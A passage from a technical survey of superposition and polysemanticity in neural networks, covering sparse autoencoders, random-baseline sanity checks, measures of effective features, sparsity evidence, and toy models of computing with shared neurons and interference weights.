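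A probe may need several neurons even when there is no superposition. For example, an "athlete" feature could be spread over separate neurons for different sports. Only one of those neurons would fire for a given athlete, whereas all three "social security" neurons fire for the same phrase. A feature such as "living female soccer player" is harder to classify, because a probe could combine one neuron for each property.

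Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the models use neurons that seemed to respond only to a particular context, such as French text, by setting them to zero. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing the French neuron increased the loss on French text by 8% on average and barely affected other text. In the largest model, which has about 40 times as many neurons, removing one increased the loss by only 0.2%. These experiments show that the models use some apparently dedicated neurons, but they didn't include the neurons that jointly represent compound words.

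### Dictionaries larger than the layer

Sparse probing can only find features that researchers have thought of and labeled. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a dictionary of directions from the activations alone. It converts an activation vector h into a long list of values a_i, most of them zero, and rebuilds h from them:

a = ReLU(W_e (h − b_d) + b_e)

ĥ = b_d + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + ...

Here W_e is the encoder's weight matrix, b_d and b_e are biases, and each d_i is a learned direction. Training minimizes the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty on the size of the values a_i, which encourages the autoencoder to use few directions at a time. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. The latents may not match the network's own features.

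Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model. One neuron in the layer responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors and examined one with 4,096 latents in detail. They reported that its typical latent was interpretable and that several latents had specific causal effects but did not correspond to any neuron.

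They deliberately used a weak encoder, one weighted sum followed by a ReLU, because that is close to what the next layer of a network can compute. More powerful sparse coding methods might recover features that the network itself cannot read.

Templeton and colleagues extended the method to the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and others to more abstract subjects such as sarcasm or errors in code. Many responded to the same subject in different languages and in images, although the researchers had trained the dictionaries only on text. Raising or lowering a latent's value changed the model's output in ways that fit the latent's apparent meaning.

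These interventions are evidence that models use individual directions in their computations, but they don't show that models use more directions than they have dimensions. Templeton and colleagues also acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to test whether the latents faithfully capture the model's computations.

The experimenter chooses the size of the dictionary, so that size is not evidence of superposition either. The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. In the largest, 65% were "dead", meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Without the dead latents, the three dictionaries had about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million. These counts are all far larger than the width of any known language model, but the number of live latents kept growing with the size of the dictionary, so none of the counts can be taken as the number of features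 in the model.

### Do random directions work as well?

If a dictionary's scores show that it has found real features, a dictionary of random directions should score much worse. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on activations from a 2,304-dimensional layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. In one control, they fixed the directions d_i at random values and trained only the encoder. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights, which largely determine when each latent fires, at random values and trained the directions and thresholds.

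The table gives results for JumpReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders, two common types that limit the number of active latents in different ways.

| Measure | Fully trained | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy in detecting a concept from one latent (BatchTopK) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Causal editing score (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

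Trained and random dictionaries score almost the same on concept detection. Guessing would score 0.5. Among tens of thousands of latents, a few are likely to correlate with any concept by chance.

A random dictionary can also reconstruct activations surprisingly well, because the encoder uses different directions for each input. Gaussian noise in 2,304 dimensions has no features, and a fixed set of 160 directions explains about 7% of its variance. By a rough calculation, selecting the 160 best-matching of 73,728 random directions for each input raises this to about 40%. Researchers should therefore compare explained variance with such a baseline rather than with zero.

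The editing test transfers latent values from one subject to another, using a trained mask to select which latents to transfer. For example, an edit might be meant to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak. Random directions can work here because a suitable set can approximate almost any change to the activations. A good score shows that the activations contain separable information about countries and languages, not that individual latents match the model's features.

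A third control came closest to matching the fully trained dictionaries. Its directions started at random and could move during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. These dictionaries explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the fully trained ones. When one language model described each latent and another used the description to predict where it fires, the predictions were 88% accurate for the control and 90% for the fully trained dictionaries. The control dictionaries matched or exceeded the fully trained ones in editing.

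However, these directions are not entirely random, because a cosine limit of 0.8 lets training turn them by up to 37 degrees. A direction that starts at a right angle to a real feature can therefore end up with a cosine of 0.6 to it, far more than the typical overlap of about 0.02 between random directions in this space. The control shows that the scores do not require accurate directions, but it doesn't show that training learned nothing. The fixed random directions are a cleaner test, and they fell well short on reconstruction and editing.

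Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all the features were equally frequent, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered almost none of the directions, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. TopK fixes the number of active latents per input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

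When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% of all features and the other three types recovered 7–9%, nearly all among the most frequent. The test was demanding because guarantees for sparse recovery usually require the number of dimensions to be several times k log(n/k). With k = 20 and n = 3,200, k log(n/k) is about 100, the same as the number of dimensions. But TopK's success with equal frequencies shows that the directions could be found. Dictionaries trained on real models may also miss many rare features, which are the ones that toy models most readily store in shared dimensions.

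The researchers describe their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates sparse autoencoders, not a rejection of the method. The results aren't evidence against superposition either, since most of the autoencoders failed to find the features in artificial data that was built to contain 32 per dimension.

### Do untrained networks look the same?

Another control is to train the autoencoder on a randomized network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations and had a language model describe a sample of latents. In many settings, especially with the larger models, these descriptions predicted where the latents fired about as well as the descriptions for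 trained models did.

One possible explanation that Heap and colleagues consider for the similarity is that the input may already be in superposition. Even an untrained language model assigns a random vector to each of tens of thousands of tokens, in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. Exactly one token is present at each position, so a decoder can easily identify it. If each token's identity counts as a feature, the first layer has more recoverable features than dimensions before training. A second control fits this explanation. When the researchers used a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that tokens no longer had consistent directions, the descriptions worked little better than chance.

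What needs explaining in trained models is therefore whether they also superpose features that they have learned. Several comparisons suggest that their latents capture more than token identity:

- In the trained Pythia models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens. In the randomized models, they remained specific to one or a few tokens at every depth.
- For small models, the description scores did separate trained from random networks. Heap and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues had found the same for one-layer models.
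- In models trained on chess, other researchers found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests a layer's computation by using one sparse autoencoder for the layer's input and another for its output, then measuring how strongly each output latent depends on each input latent. The table of these dependencies, called the Jacobian, was sparser for trained networks than for the same networks with random weights, meaning that each output latent depended on fewer input latents. The difference was large when the autoencoders were trained to make the dependencies sparse, and smaller with ordinary autoencoders. This indicates that the latents reflect something the network learned to compute, but it doesn't determine how many features there are.

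### Mixed channels in image classifiers

Since the discovery of InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron, researchers have tried to separate the features that such neurons combine. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) studied the image classifier ResNet-50. Its channels are the convolutional equivalent of neurons, and each applies the same detector across the whole image. Channel 1660 in the penultimate layer responded strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers.

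The researchers checked which channels in the previous layer were responsible for the channel's responses to cauliflowers and to clocks. The two patterns had a cosine similarity of only 0.47, which suggested that the channel was combining two unrelated signals. They then split it into two new channels, removing the connections that mattered mainly for cauliflowers from one and those that mattered mainly for clocks from the other. A third channel corrected for the connections they still shared, so the total exactly equaled the original activation.

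On average across the channels classified as polysemantic, the first new channel had 114% of the original activation for its own class and −9% for the other class. The second new channel had 125% for its own class and −21% for the other.

The split shows that the two signals are separate in the previous layer, before they are added together. It does not recover them from the layer where they share a channel, as superposition would require. The method also defines concepts by ImageNet's 1,000 classes, fewer than the layer's 2,048 channels. The evidence therefore concerns only representation.

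In *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025) tried to suppress interference in several types of small image classifier by inserting SoLU, an activation function that strengthens large activations relative to small ones. Accuracy fell by nearly 50% in networks built from inverted bottlenecks, the blocks used in MobileNetV2 and V3, but networks modeled on ConvNeXt were almost unaffected. The researchers concluded that the inverted-bottleneck networks depend on interference.

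SoLU changes much more than interference, so other explanations are possible. Replacing batch normalization with layer normalization in the inverted bottlenecks reduced the drop to 17%, so the normalization method also mattered. The researchers measured overlap between whole feature maps rather than between the directions of identified features, and found that MobileNetV3's maps were mostly orthogonal before the change and more similar after it. The experiment changed the network without manipulating any known feature, so it is at most indirect evidence of superposition.

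### Dictionaries for vision transformers

Recent work on vision transformers comes closer to testing recovery and causal use. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) compared several dictionaries on the last layer of DINOv2, a model that turns images into general-purpose representations. The layer has 768 dimensions, and the sparse autoencoders had eight times as many latents. In the table, coherence is the similarity among the images that activate a unit most strongly, and accuracy is the share of images classified correctly from the reconstructed activations.

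| Units | Coherence | Accuracy | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 84.3% | 100% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 84.3% | 99.97% |
| TopK autoencoder | 47.6 | 82.2% | 88.6% |
| Matching pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 84.3% | 100% |

The best autoencoders found units that were more coherent than the neurons and preserved most of the information needed for classification. This is evidence that features can be recovered from the layer itself, though the same doubts about dictionary size apply as in language models. The JumpReLU autoencoder's reconstruction was almost perfect, but its latents were less coherent than the original neurons, which again shows that good reconstruction is little evidence of coherent features.

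DUNE, the researchers' own method, extends the idea of splitting channels. It takes the image regions that activate a neuron most and groups them by which inputs from the previous layer were responsible. It then divides the neuron's weights among subunits, one per group, whose outputs sum to the neuron's original activation. Any division of the weights would therefore give the same perfect accuracy. Like the split channels in ResNet-50, the subunits take their input from the previous layer, which here has 3,072 dimensions, so they do not show that the same signals can be recovered from the 768 neurons. Subunits of different neurons may also represent the same concept, so they cannot be counted as separate features.

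Bağcı and colleagues tested whether subunits causally affect the output of LLaVA-OneVision, a model that can describe images. They asked it, for example, whether an image contained a cake, identified the subunits that contributed most to answering "yes", and pushed those subunits to strongly negative values. The model then tended to leave the cake out of its caption. When compared at equal success in removing the target object, intervening on subunits preserved more of the other objects in the caption than intervening on whole neurons or autoencoder latents did.

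The subunits therefore help researchers choose which neurons to change and by how much. But each neuron's subunits are added back together before the next layer, so the rest of the model receives only their total. The experiment can't show whether the model itself distinguishes the signals that a neuron combines. To show that, researchers would need to recover the signals from the shared layer and find that later layers respond to them separately.

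## Can superposition be measured, and is real data sparse enough for it?

In the toy models, Elhage and colleagues could count features per dimension as ‖W‖_F²/m, the inverse of D*, because they knew W. In a trained network nobody knows the feature directions, and the directions that a sparse autoencoder learns are a poor substitute. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) applied the formula to autoencoder weights from toy models and got values of 0.1 to 0.7 instead of the expected 1 to 4. The penalty that keeps an autoencoder sparse also changes the lengths of its weight vectors, and doubling every weight quadruples the count.

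### Effective features

Bereska and colleagues instead measure how much each latent is active:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the layer's activations and run it on many inputs.
2. Add up each latent's activations over all the inputs and divide by the total for all latents. This gives latent i a share p_i, and the shares sum to 1.
3. Calculate the Shannon entropy of the shares, H = −(the sum over i of p_i ln p_i), which is larger when activity is spread over more latents.
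4. Take F = e^H as the effective number of features, and divide by the number of neurons to get ψ = F/m.

If four latents are equally active, each has a share of 1/4, so H = ln 4 and F = 4. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, H is about 0.94 and F is about 2.6. In a layer with two neurons, ψ is 2 in the first case and about 1.3 in the second, and both count as superposition because they are above 1.

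Ecologists use the same formula to count the species in a habitat while giving rare species less weight than common ones. It belongs to a family called Hill numbers, defined as (the sum over i of p_i^q)^(1/(1−q)), where a higher order q gives rare items less weight.

| Order q | Four equal shares | Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (counts every active latent) | 4 | 4 |
| 1 (the limit, equal to e^H) | 4 | 2.6 |
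| 2 | 4 | 1.9 |

The ratio r that Guo and colleagues used to count represented features is the Hill number of order 2, applied to squared lengths.

Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, citing Shannon's source coding theorem. But that theorem is about how many bits it takes to identify one item drawn from a distribution. Keeping 1,000 independent features entirely separate takes 1,000 orthogonal directions, however rare the features are. In one of the paper's examples, a network with 1,000 interpretable features has an F of only 50 because most of them rarely activate. With 100 neurons, ψ would be 0.5, which indicates no superposition, even though the layer would hold ten features per dimension if all 1,000 were recoverable. The measure gives the least weight to rare features, which are the best candidates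 for superposition.

### How well the measure works

The toy-model validation used 100 networks, each with 20 features and five neurons, trained at sparsity levels from 0.001 to 0.999. Bereska and colleagues calculated reference values from the known weights, then estimated them from activations alone using autoencoders with 40 latents. The estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values. This shows that the measure tracks changes in superposition across these models, but the correlation would be just as high if every estimate were doubled.

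F also depends on the autoencoder's settings. In a network with 64 hidden neurons, the researchers varied the dictionary from 0.5 to 16 times the layer's width. With a sparsity penalty coefficient of at least 0.1, F leveled off as the dictionary grew, although a coefficient of 10 suppressed the features altogether. At 0.01, F kept growing because the autoencoder split features into finer pieces. The researchers therefore recommend comparing F only between networks measured with the same settings, and treating it as a relative measure rather than a literal count.

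The calculation doesn't test whether the latents correspond to features. Gaussian noise that varies equally in every direction has no features, but nothing in it would lead an autoencoder to use some latents more than others, so F could come close to the size of the dictionary.

### Results in trained networks

For the language model Pythia-70M, Bereska and colleagues used existing dictionaries of 32,768 latents. In one early layer with 512 dimensions, about 21,000 latents were active at least once. The paper's text gives F for this layer as 5,600, or 11 per dimension, but a figure caption gives 10,000, or about 20 per dimension. Both ratios are well above 1, but they depend on the dictionary's latents being the model's features, which is uncertain.

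Smaller experiments tested whether the measure responds to changes in a network:

- **Dropout.** Switching off random neurons during training reduced F by up to half. A likely reason is that each feature then needs several neurons as a precaution, which leaves room for fewer features. Earlier work had found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic, so polysemanticity and superposition can move in opposite directions.
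- **Sudden generalization.** A network learning addition modulo 53 first memorized its examples and later generalized abruptly. F fell sharply at that moment, in what appears to be a single training run.
- **Algorithmic tasks.** The researchers squeezed transformers that reverse or sort short sequences into fewer and fewer dimensions. ψ rose to about 1 and stopped there. With still fewer dimensions, F fell and performance eventually collapsed.

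The algorithmic result fits the theory, because most features in these tasks are active on every input, and dense features should not share dimensions. However, the researchers had expected a range of superposition levels and proposed this explanation afterwards. They also applied the measure to adversarially trained networks, where F sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

### Other ways to count

Measures based on the covariance of activations, such as effective rank, count the dimensions a representation occupies. This count cannot exceed the number of neurons, m, so it cannot detect superposition. Bereska and colleagues first tried a similar approach on the latents but abandoned it because latents computed linearly from m neurons have a covariance matrix of rank at most m, however many latents there are.

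The packing degree defined by Shi and colleagues is closer to what superposition means because it counts recoverable features, but it requires a list of known features. For example, Prieto and colleagues' counts for the 800-dimensional bag-of-words network give 5.7 words in superposition per dimension.

Shi and colleagues also define the superposition benefit, which is the reconstruction error of the best orthogonal code of the same width minus the network's error. For the earlier example of two on/off features in one dimension, the benefit at p = 0.1 is at least 0.09 − 0.02 = 0.07. The benefit can be negative, which would mean the network shares dimensions when it would do better not to. Like the previous measure, this one requires known features, so neither can yet replace F in an ordinary language model.

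### How rare are features in natural data?

The toy-model theory mostly assumes that features are rare, roughly independent and far more numerous than dimensions. Rarity matters more than independence, which clearly fails in text, where "December" and "Christmas" occur together. Features that occur together can still share dimensions, but they share them differently.

The classical evidence that real data is sparse comes from photographs. Bruno Olshausen and David Field (1996) trained a code to describe small patches of natural images with few active elements, and it learned edge detectors resembling cells in the visual cortex. These detectors respond weakly to most patches and strongly to a few, so their responses have high kurtosis, which favors features sharing dimensions in the quadratic network of Scherlis and colleagues.

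However, a feature can have high kurtosis without being absent from most inputs. Suppose half the patches are low-contrast and half are high-contrast, and a detector's responses are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 on the low-contrast patches and 3 on the high-contrast ones. The kurtosis is 3 × 41/25 ≈ 4.9, above the Gaussian value of 3, but the response is almost never exactly zero. Contrast also affects all the detectors on a patch together, so their strong responses tend to coincide, which makes interference worse.

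Evidence about how rarely features are active in language models comes mainly from dictionaries. In the dictionaries Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, so the average live latent fired on less than 0.03% of tokens in the smallest dictionary and less than 0.003% in the largest. The model was the same, so the tenfold difference comes from dictionary size.

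The spread around these averages is wide. In Pythia-70M, the latents' shares of activity follow a power law, with a few large shares and many small ones. Templeton and colleagues found that the dictionary size needed to find a concept depends systematically on how often the concept occurs. A theory that assumes all features are equally frequent doesn't describe the most common or the rarest features well.

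The table estimates how sparse activations need to be in a layer of 2,304 dimensions, as in Gemma-2-2B, with a dictionary of n = 73,728 latents, the size that Korznikov and colleagues used. If the directions are random and each of the k active latents has a value of 1, the interference on a reading is typically about √(k/2304). The table shows how many inactive latents would wrongly pass a threshold of one half, and the ratio of the width to k log(n/k), which usually has to be well above 1 for sparse recovery.

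| Active latents k | False detections | Width divided by k log(n/k) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | about 5 | 7.7 |
| 80 | about 270 | 4.2 |
| 160 | about 2,100 | 2.3 |

With 40 active latents, a simple threshold nearly works for detecting them. With 160, its false detections outnumber true ones by 13 to one, and even sparse optimization might work poorly. Trained directions are not random, so a real network may do better. Benchmark comparisons described by Shi and colleagues use dictionaries with 40 to 200 active latents, which includes both cases.

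### Features that are active much of the time

Some latents fire often. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. To test whether these dense latents were an artifact of training the autoencoder, they removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from one layer's activations and trained a new autoencoder on the rest. The new autoencoder learned far fewer dense latents than the original, whereas removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents did not have this effect. Something in the model's activations therefore produces the dense latents.

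Many autoencoder latents form pairs with nearly opposite directions. Latents cannot be negative, so an autoencoder needs two of them to describe one quantity that can be positive or negative. Counting both as features would overstate the number of features in the layer. The antipodal pairs in toy models are different because each consists of two unrelated features that share a dimension.

Some dense latents track a token's position in a sentence, paragraph or document, and others promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter. One pair tracks the uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions. Removing the information along that pair's direction made the predictions less uncertain, which is evidence that the model uses this information. Position and uncertainty are relevant at every token, so it makes sense that the latents for them are dense.

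Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Even if all of them are real features, the model could still use superposition. In the layer just before the output, 21 letter latents made up 20% of the dense latents, so there were about 105 in total. Giving each a dedicated dimension, as toy models do with common features, would take up less than 5% of the layer's 2,304 dimensions and leave the rest available for sparse features in superposition.

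### What dictionaries leave unexplained

If activations were nothing but sparse sums of feature directions, a large enough dictionary should be able to reconstruct them almost perfectly. In practice, the error seems to level off. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted the unexplained fraction of the variance with a curve that Shi and colleagues give as

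0.186 + 2.708 × (number of latents)^(−0.317)

The curve gives 31% unexplained at 16,384 latents and 22% at about a million. It never falls below 18.6%, but that limit is an extrapolation beyond the measured dictionaries.

The error also has structure. Across dictionaries for Gemma and Llama models, a linear function of the original activation predicted the error vector with an average R² between 0.15 and 0.72. Engels and colleagues take this to mean that dictionaries mostly miss some large linear subspaces. With the number of active latents fixed, the part of the error that a linear function could not predict stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew. The researchers also trained a new autoencoder on each part, and the one for the unpredictable part reconstructed it less well and had less interpretable latents. Leaving out the unpredictable part still increased the model's prediction loss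 in proportion to that part's size.

The variance that a sparse autoencoder leaves unexplained may come from a dense component of the activations that no sparse code describes well. But the autoencoder can cause errors too. A penalty on activation size makes it underestimate the strength of features even when it has found the right directions. Curved features may take many latents to approximate closely, and very rare features may need larger dictionaries than anyone has trained. The amount of unexplained variance therefore doesn't measure how much dense structure there is.

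### Testing sparsity without assuming it

The researcher controls how sparse a dictionary's latents are, by fixing the number of active latents or adjusting a penalty. Low activation frequencies in any dictionary therefore cannot by themselves show that the model's features are sparse.

A sparse objective can even reward latents that don't exist in the data. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and others on data with only two true features, each the center of a Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalties, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents scored better on reconstruction and sparsity combined than the best dictionary of two latents.

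The penalty can also make a common feature look rarer than it is. Suppose one feature is "starts with S" and another is the word "short". Both are present whenever "short" occurs, so an accurate dictionary would activate a latent for each. Training can reduce the penalty by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and leaving the "starts with S" latent off for that word. The reconstruction is identical, but the measured frequency of "starts with S" is too low. This is called absorption, and Shi and colleagues report that researchers found this same case in Gemma-2-2B.

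Comparisons with data that lacks sparse structure help somewhat. In work by Gao and others, covered in the survey, larger dictionaries reduced the error much faster on GPT-2 small's activations than on Gaussian noise with the same number of dimensions. The fitted exponents were −0.26 for GPT-2 and −0.04 for noise, so doubling the dictionary reduces the size-dependent part of the error by about 16% for GPT-2 and under 3% for noise. Activations are evidently easier to describe sparsely than noise is. A stricter control would use noise with the same covariance as the activations, since correlations between dimensions also make data easier to compress.

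In a more independent test, researchers would choose the features before looking at the activations. They could count from the inputs alone how often each feature occurs and which ones occur together, then test whether a decoder recovers them on new data. Board games are suitable because their rules define the features. In one chess study that Shi and colleagues review, linear probes detected board properties with a score of 0.98 out of 1, while the best sparse dictionaries scored 0.48. Dictionaries for an untrained network scored 0.11. The untrained control matters because probes on that network still scored 0.89 for castling rights, which are partly predictable from the move number.

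The list would demonstrate superposition as well as sparsity only if it contained more recoverable features than the layer has dimensions. Researchers could then retrain the network on data in which some of those features are more common. If features can share dimensions because they are rare, the directions of the features that became more common should overlap less with those of other features.

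## How do networks compute with shared neurons, and can the neurons be interpreted one by one?

The toy models described so far compress features into a layer and then reconstruct them. Real networks also use neurons to compute new features from old ones, and the neurons' activation function gives the layer a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues therefore built two more toy models with neurons in the hidden layer.

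### From one feature per neuron to many

The first model adds a ReLU to the hidden layer of the ReLU output model:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(W^T h + b)

Rotating the hidden layer would now change what the model computes, so W itself is meaningful. Column i shows which neurons feature i uses. The researchers trained the model with n = 10 features, m = 5 neurons and importances of 0.75^i. The table describes the lowest-loss network they found at each activation probability.

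| Activation probability p | Neurons with one feature | Shared neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and above | 5 | None |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 3 features in 2 neurons |
| 0.15 | 2 | 5 features in 3 neurons |
| 0.12 | 1 | 6 features in 4 neurons |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 8 features in 5 neurons |
| 0.04 and below | 0 | Each feature uses a pair of neurons |

The last arrangement has room for all ten features, because five neurons form exactly ten pairs.

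When three features A, B and C share two neurons, their weights point along (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), respectively. After the ReLU, A activates both neurons, B activates only the first, and C activates only the second. If the weights are equally strong, the two activations sum to twice as much for A as for B or C, so a negative bias can filter out false readings.

An important weakness of this model is that copying the input does not require a ReLU in the hidden layer. When Elhage and colleagues gave the hidden neurons biases, training made all the biases positive, so the neurons stayed in the range where a ReLU has no effect.

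### Computing absolute values

The second model needs its hidden ReLU, because it has to output the absolute value of each feature. Active features now range from −1 to 1, and the model has separate weights for input and output:

h = ReLU(W_in x)

y′ = ReLU(W_out h + b)

Two ReLU neurons can compute |x|, one responding to positive values of x and the other to negative values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A network with three features and six neurons learned exactly this solution.

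The researchers then trained networks with 100 features and 40 neurons, enough for only 20 features if each has two neurons to itself. At p = 0.3, every neuron still served a single feature. At p = 0.03, a few neurons each served many unimportant features, while the rest remained monosemantic. At p = 0.001, all neurons were highly polysemantic. Gradient descent therefore found weights that approximately compute a nonlinear function for more features than separate neurons could handle.

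Elhage and colleagues worked out how one of these networks shared neurons. The obvious way to share a neuron between two features would be to have it compute ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and contribute equally to both outputs. Whenever one feature activated the neuron, though, the other output would receive an error of the same size.

The trained network instead used input weights such as [2, −1/2] and output weights such as [1/2, 2]. Each feature still contributes the right amount to its own output, because the magnitudes of its two weights multiply to 1. But x_1 = 1 causes a false reading of 4 on the second output, while x_2 = −1 causes a false reading of only 1/4 on the first. Another neuron removes the large error by strongly inhibiting the second output whenever x_1 is positive. The table uses an inhibition of 5x_1, chosen for illustration.

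| Input (x_1, x_2) | Correct outputs | First output | Second output without inhibition | Second output with inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| (0, −1) | 0, 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 1, 1 | 5/4 | 5 | 0 |

The inhibition turns a large positive error into a negative reading, which the output ReLU sets to zero. The network then misses the second feature when both are active, but sparse features are rarely active together.

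### How much can shared neurons compute?

Theoretical work on this question often uses the logical AND of two on/off features. A single neuron can compute it as ReLU(x_i + x_j − 1), which is 1 only if both features are on. With 1,000 features, computing the AND of every pair would take 499,500 neurons if each pair had its own.

In 2024, Hänni and colleagues studied how a network can compute the ANDs of pairs of features with far fewer neurons than ANDs. In a simple version, each neuron adds up a random 5% of the features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. To read the AND of features i and j, we average all the neurons that include both. With 16,000 neurons, about 40 include any given pair. Suppose three features are on. If both i and j are on, the average is typically about 1.05. If only one of them is on, the average is typically about 0.1, because a few of those neurons also include another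 active feature. A threshold of one half separates the two cases almost every time. This version uses about one neuron for every 31 ANDs.

This network always computes every AND. A harder requirement is that a network of a given size should be able to compute any list of ANDs, with the right choice of weights. We can limit the length of these lists by counting bits. Take a layer with 1,000 neurons whose input and output each have 1,000 dimensions, and assume the directions of the input and output features are fixed in advance. The layer has two million weights, which hold 16 million bits at 8 bits each. If there are 10,000 input features, specifying one pair takes about 26 bits. Different lists require different weights, so the layer can compute lists of at most about 626,000 ANDs.

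In general, this limit grows roughly as m² divided by a logarithm of the number of features, while the number of nearly orthogonal directions available for storing the results grows exponentially with m. Adler and Shavit proved a similar gap in 2024. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, a fixed-depth network that can compute every task in certain families of sparse on/off tasks must be wider than a layer that only stores the outputs. The number of features a layer can store is therefore a poor guide to how many it can compute.

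Researchers disagree about whether training finds such solutions. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features using only 50 neurons. Its loss was lower than it would have been if it had computed 50 of the functions exactly and ignored the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues attributed this advantage to the way the features entered the network. Their directions overlapped slightly, so the path that bypassed the neurons mixed the features and added small errors to the output, which the neurons could cancel to reduce the loss. Without this mixing, the advantage disappeared. The absolute-value model has no path that bypasses its neurons.

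### Why single neurons can mislead

Researchers often interpret a neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it most. In the absolute-value model, many neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and secondary features with smaller ones. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 for feature A and 0.4 for feature B, and the features are equally common, with active values spread uniformly from 0 to 1. When only one of them is active, every activation above 0.4 comes from A, but about 71% of those below 0.4 come from B. Someone who looked only at the strongest activations would conclude that the neuron detects A.

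Elhage and colleagues noted that neurons in real language models often behave this way. The choice of dataset also affects how a neuron is interpreted, since a dataset may contain only some of the inputs the neuron responds to. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) cites 2021 work by Bolukbasi and colleagues, which found that explanations of the same neuron changed from one dataset to another.

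Even a correct finding that a neuron is polysemantic does not show that the network lacked room, because features can end up on the same neuron through random initialization. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) called this incidental polysemanticity. Suppose each of n features settles on one of m neurons at random. The expected number of pairs that share a neuron is

n(n − 1)/(2m)

If each of 1,000 features is assigned at random to one of 10,000 neurons, about 50 pairs of features will share a neuron on average, even though there are ten neurons per feature. Reducing this to one pair would take roughly 500,000 neurons. Making a network somewhat wider may therefore leave many neurons polysemantic.

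### Connections that serve no purpose

Interpreting a network also requires knowing how its features affect each other. Once researchers have found feature directions in two layers, they can use the weights between the layers to calculate how strongly each feature in the first drives each feature in the second. But if the features are in superposition, some of these connections exist only because directions overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

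The ReLU output model is a simple example if we treat it as a circuit that copies each feature to itself. The connection from feature i to feature j is W_i · W_j, which should be 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. In a pentagon, each feature also has connections of 0.309 and −0.809 to the others. These connections affect the output but have no function in the circuit.

Olah and colleagues trained two copies of a model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, starting from different random weights. The useful connections were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Earlier comparisons of two small language models showed a similar pattern in the connections from features to output tokens, which suggests that real networks have interference weights too.

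Researchers could remove interference weights by ignoring small connections only if those weights were always smaller than the useful connections. To test whether they are, Olah and colleagues trained a network to approximate a more complicated circuit, with 128 features in 16 dimensions. The interference weights and useful connections overlapped in size, as they also appear to do for at least one feature in a real language model.

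A more principled test is to remove a connection and check whether the loss increases, but two layers with ten million features each would have 10¹⁴ possible connections to test. Olah and colleagues tried rules that need less computation, such as ranking connections by size or by average effect. They looked much more promising when the researchers judged them by how much of the useful effect they kept than by how many useful connections they found.

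Separating the two kinds of connection may not always make sense. Suppose two features form an antipodal pair in one dimension, and the network has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both, so it can't be split into one part for each feature. The researchers called their note very preliminary and asked readers to have low confidence in its claims. They were also unsure whether one can ignore interference weights when studying a model's safety.

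### Three remedies

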